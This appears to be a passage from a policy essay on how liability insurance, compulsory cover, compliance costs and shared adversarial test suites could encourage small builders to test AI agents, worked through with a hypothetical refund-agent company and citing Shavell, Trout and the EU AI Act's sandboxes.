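Insurance exclusions for AI can make a builder more careful. An insurer that covers AI without asking about it charges the same premium whether or not the builder tests, and pays if the agent fails. An exclusion puts the builder's own money back at risk, but it also means victims can collect only what the builder owns.

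### When insurance would reward testing

An insurer could charge less for a tested agent. Suppose the builder with $500,000 buys $500,000 of cover at a price that matches the risk. Testing would lower the premium from $50,000 to $20,000. It would also still protect the builder's own money, a benefit worth about $30,000. The two benefits total about $60,000, slightly more than the $55,000 cost of testing, so the builder would test even though the insurance would cover only a fifth of the possible harm.

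If an insurer can't tell which builders have tested, it can't charge them less, and insurance makes the problem worse. A fully insured builder who pays a flat premium gains nothing by preventing a claim. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance improves care if insurers can observe how much care is taken, but if they can't, it can leave people less careful than they would be without insurance.

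Insurers are still far from pricing agents precisely. Claims Journal reports that they have little data on past losses from AI. Checking an agent also costs the same however small the premium is. If examining the refund agent would cost $5,000 and the premium is $3,000, the insurer will probably rely on a questionnaire instead, which reveals little.

Cheap tests are a more realistic starting point. Suppose a $525 set of automated attacks, followed by repairs, lowered the chance of a failure by one percentage point. On a policy with $100,000 of cover, that would justify a $1,000 discount. The insurer could run the attacks itself instead of trusting the builder's account. A service like Harbor's could go further, because it would monitor what the agent does every day.

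*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers reduced harm and cases in which they failed to. Some enforced safety codes, audited their customers or paid for safety research. Others set prices too low to win business, or encouraged superficial compliance. Competition between insurers can therefore weaken the reward for testing. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and much less for small risks and accidents that hurt the buyer. A leak from the refund agent would hurt outsiders but wouldn't be a catastrophe, so his framework gives only modest reason to expect insurance to help there.

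If insurance were compulsory, builders who don't want it would have to buy it. On the same assumptions, the refund company would need about $750,000 of cover for testing to pay for itself. The premium for that much cover would be about $30,000 a year if the company tested and $75,000 if it didn't, before the insurer added its own costs. Full cover would cost $100,000 even with testing, which is a lot for a company with six months' money left.

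Shavell's 2005 paper shows that some people can't pay the insurance premium even though their activity does more good than harm, so the best requirement may be less than full cover. A law that required builders to own a minimum amount would shut out even more of them. In an example from the 1986 paper, an accident at a chemical plant could cost millions, but because accidents are rare, the expected loss is only about $100,000. A rule that only firms with $2 million may operate such a plant would exclude owners who could easily cover that expected loss.

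### Compliance costs and shared tests

Required tests, insurance and audits have fixed costs, so they burden the smallest companies most. Critics object that such rules protect large firms from competition. ACT cites European Commission estimates that compliance costs hundreds of thousands of euros for one high-risk product.

The figure comes second-hand from a group that wants lighter rules, and it is a forecast. Nobody can have measured the full cost of complying with the high-risk duties yet, because they don't apply until December 2027. Estimates for high-risk products are also of little use in predicting the cost of a rule that only required the refund company to run automated attacks and prove that its $100 limit works.

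Still, a rule that costs as much as the founders have in the bank would close their company. Having fewer competitors wouldn't necessarily reduce security, because in Jo's model each remaining firm invests more in it as others leave, until only one is left. But customers would have less choice and would probably pay more, and shops would find it harder to punish a careless builder by switching to another.

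Shared tests could reduce the cost without exempting anyone. If a hundred companies that make shop agents split the cost of a $20,000 collection of attack emails and difficult refund cases, each would pay $200. The organisation running the tests would have to keep some cases secret, or builders could tune their agents to pass them. The refund company would still need to test its own payment code and permissions, which no other company has.

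The nearest thing in European law is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. National authorities have until August 2, 2027, to set up at least one, and the EU's AI Office may create another with priority for small companies, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The AI Office's sandbox is for systems covered by Article 75(1) of the AI Act. That article mainly covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model, so a builder who rents a model may not qualify.

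Sandboxes provide supervision and advice, but they don't necessarily run a builder's tests. ACT complains that the EU-level sandbox's entry requirements and benefits to companies remain unclear. It also warns of a shortage of organisations authorised to assess high-risk systems. If shared testing services had the same shortage, waiting for a test could cost a small builder more than the test itself. At $20,000 for each month of delay, a three-month wait for a free test would cost the refund company $60,000, more than the $55,000 testing cost that deterred its founders.
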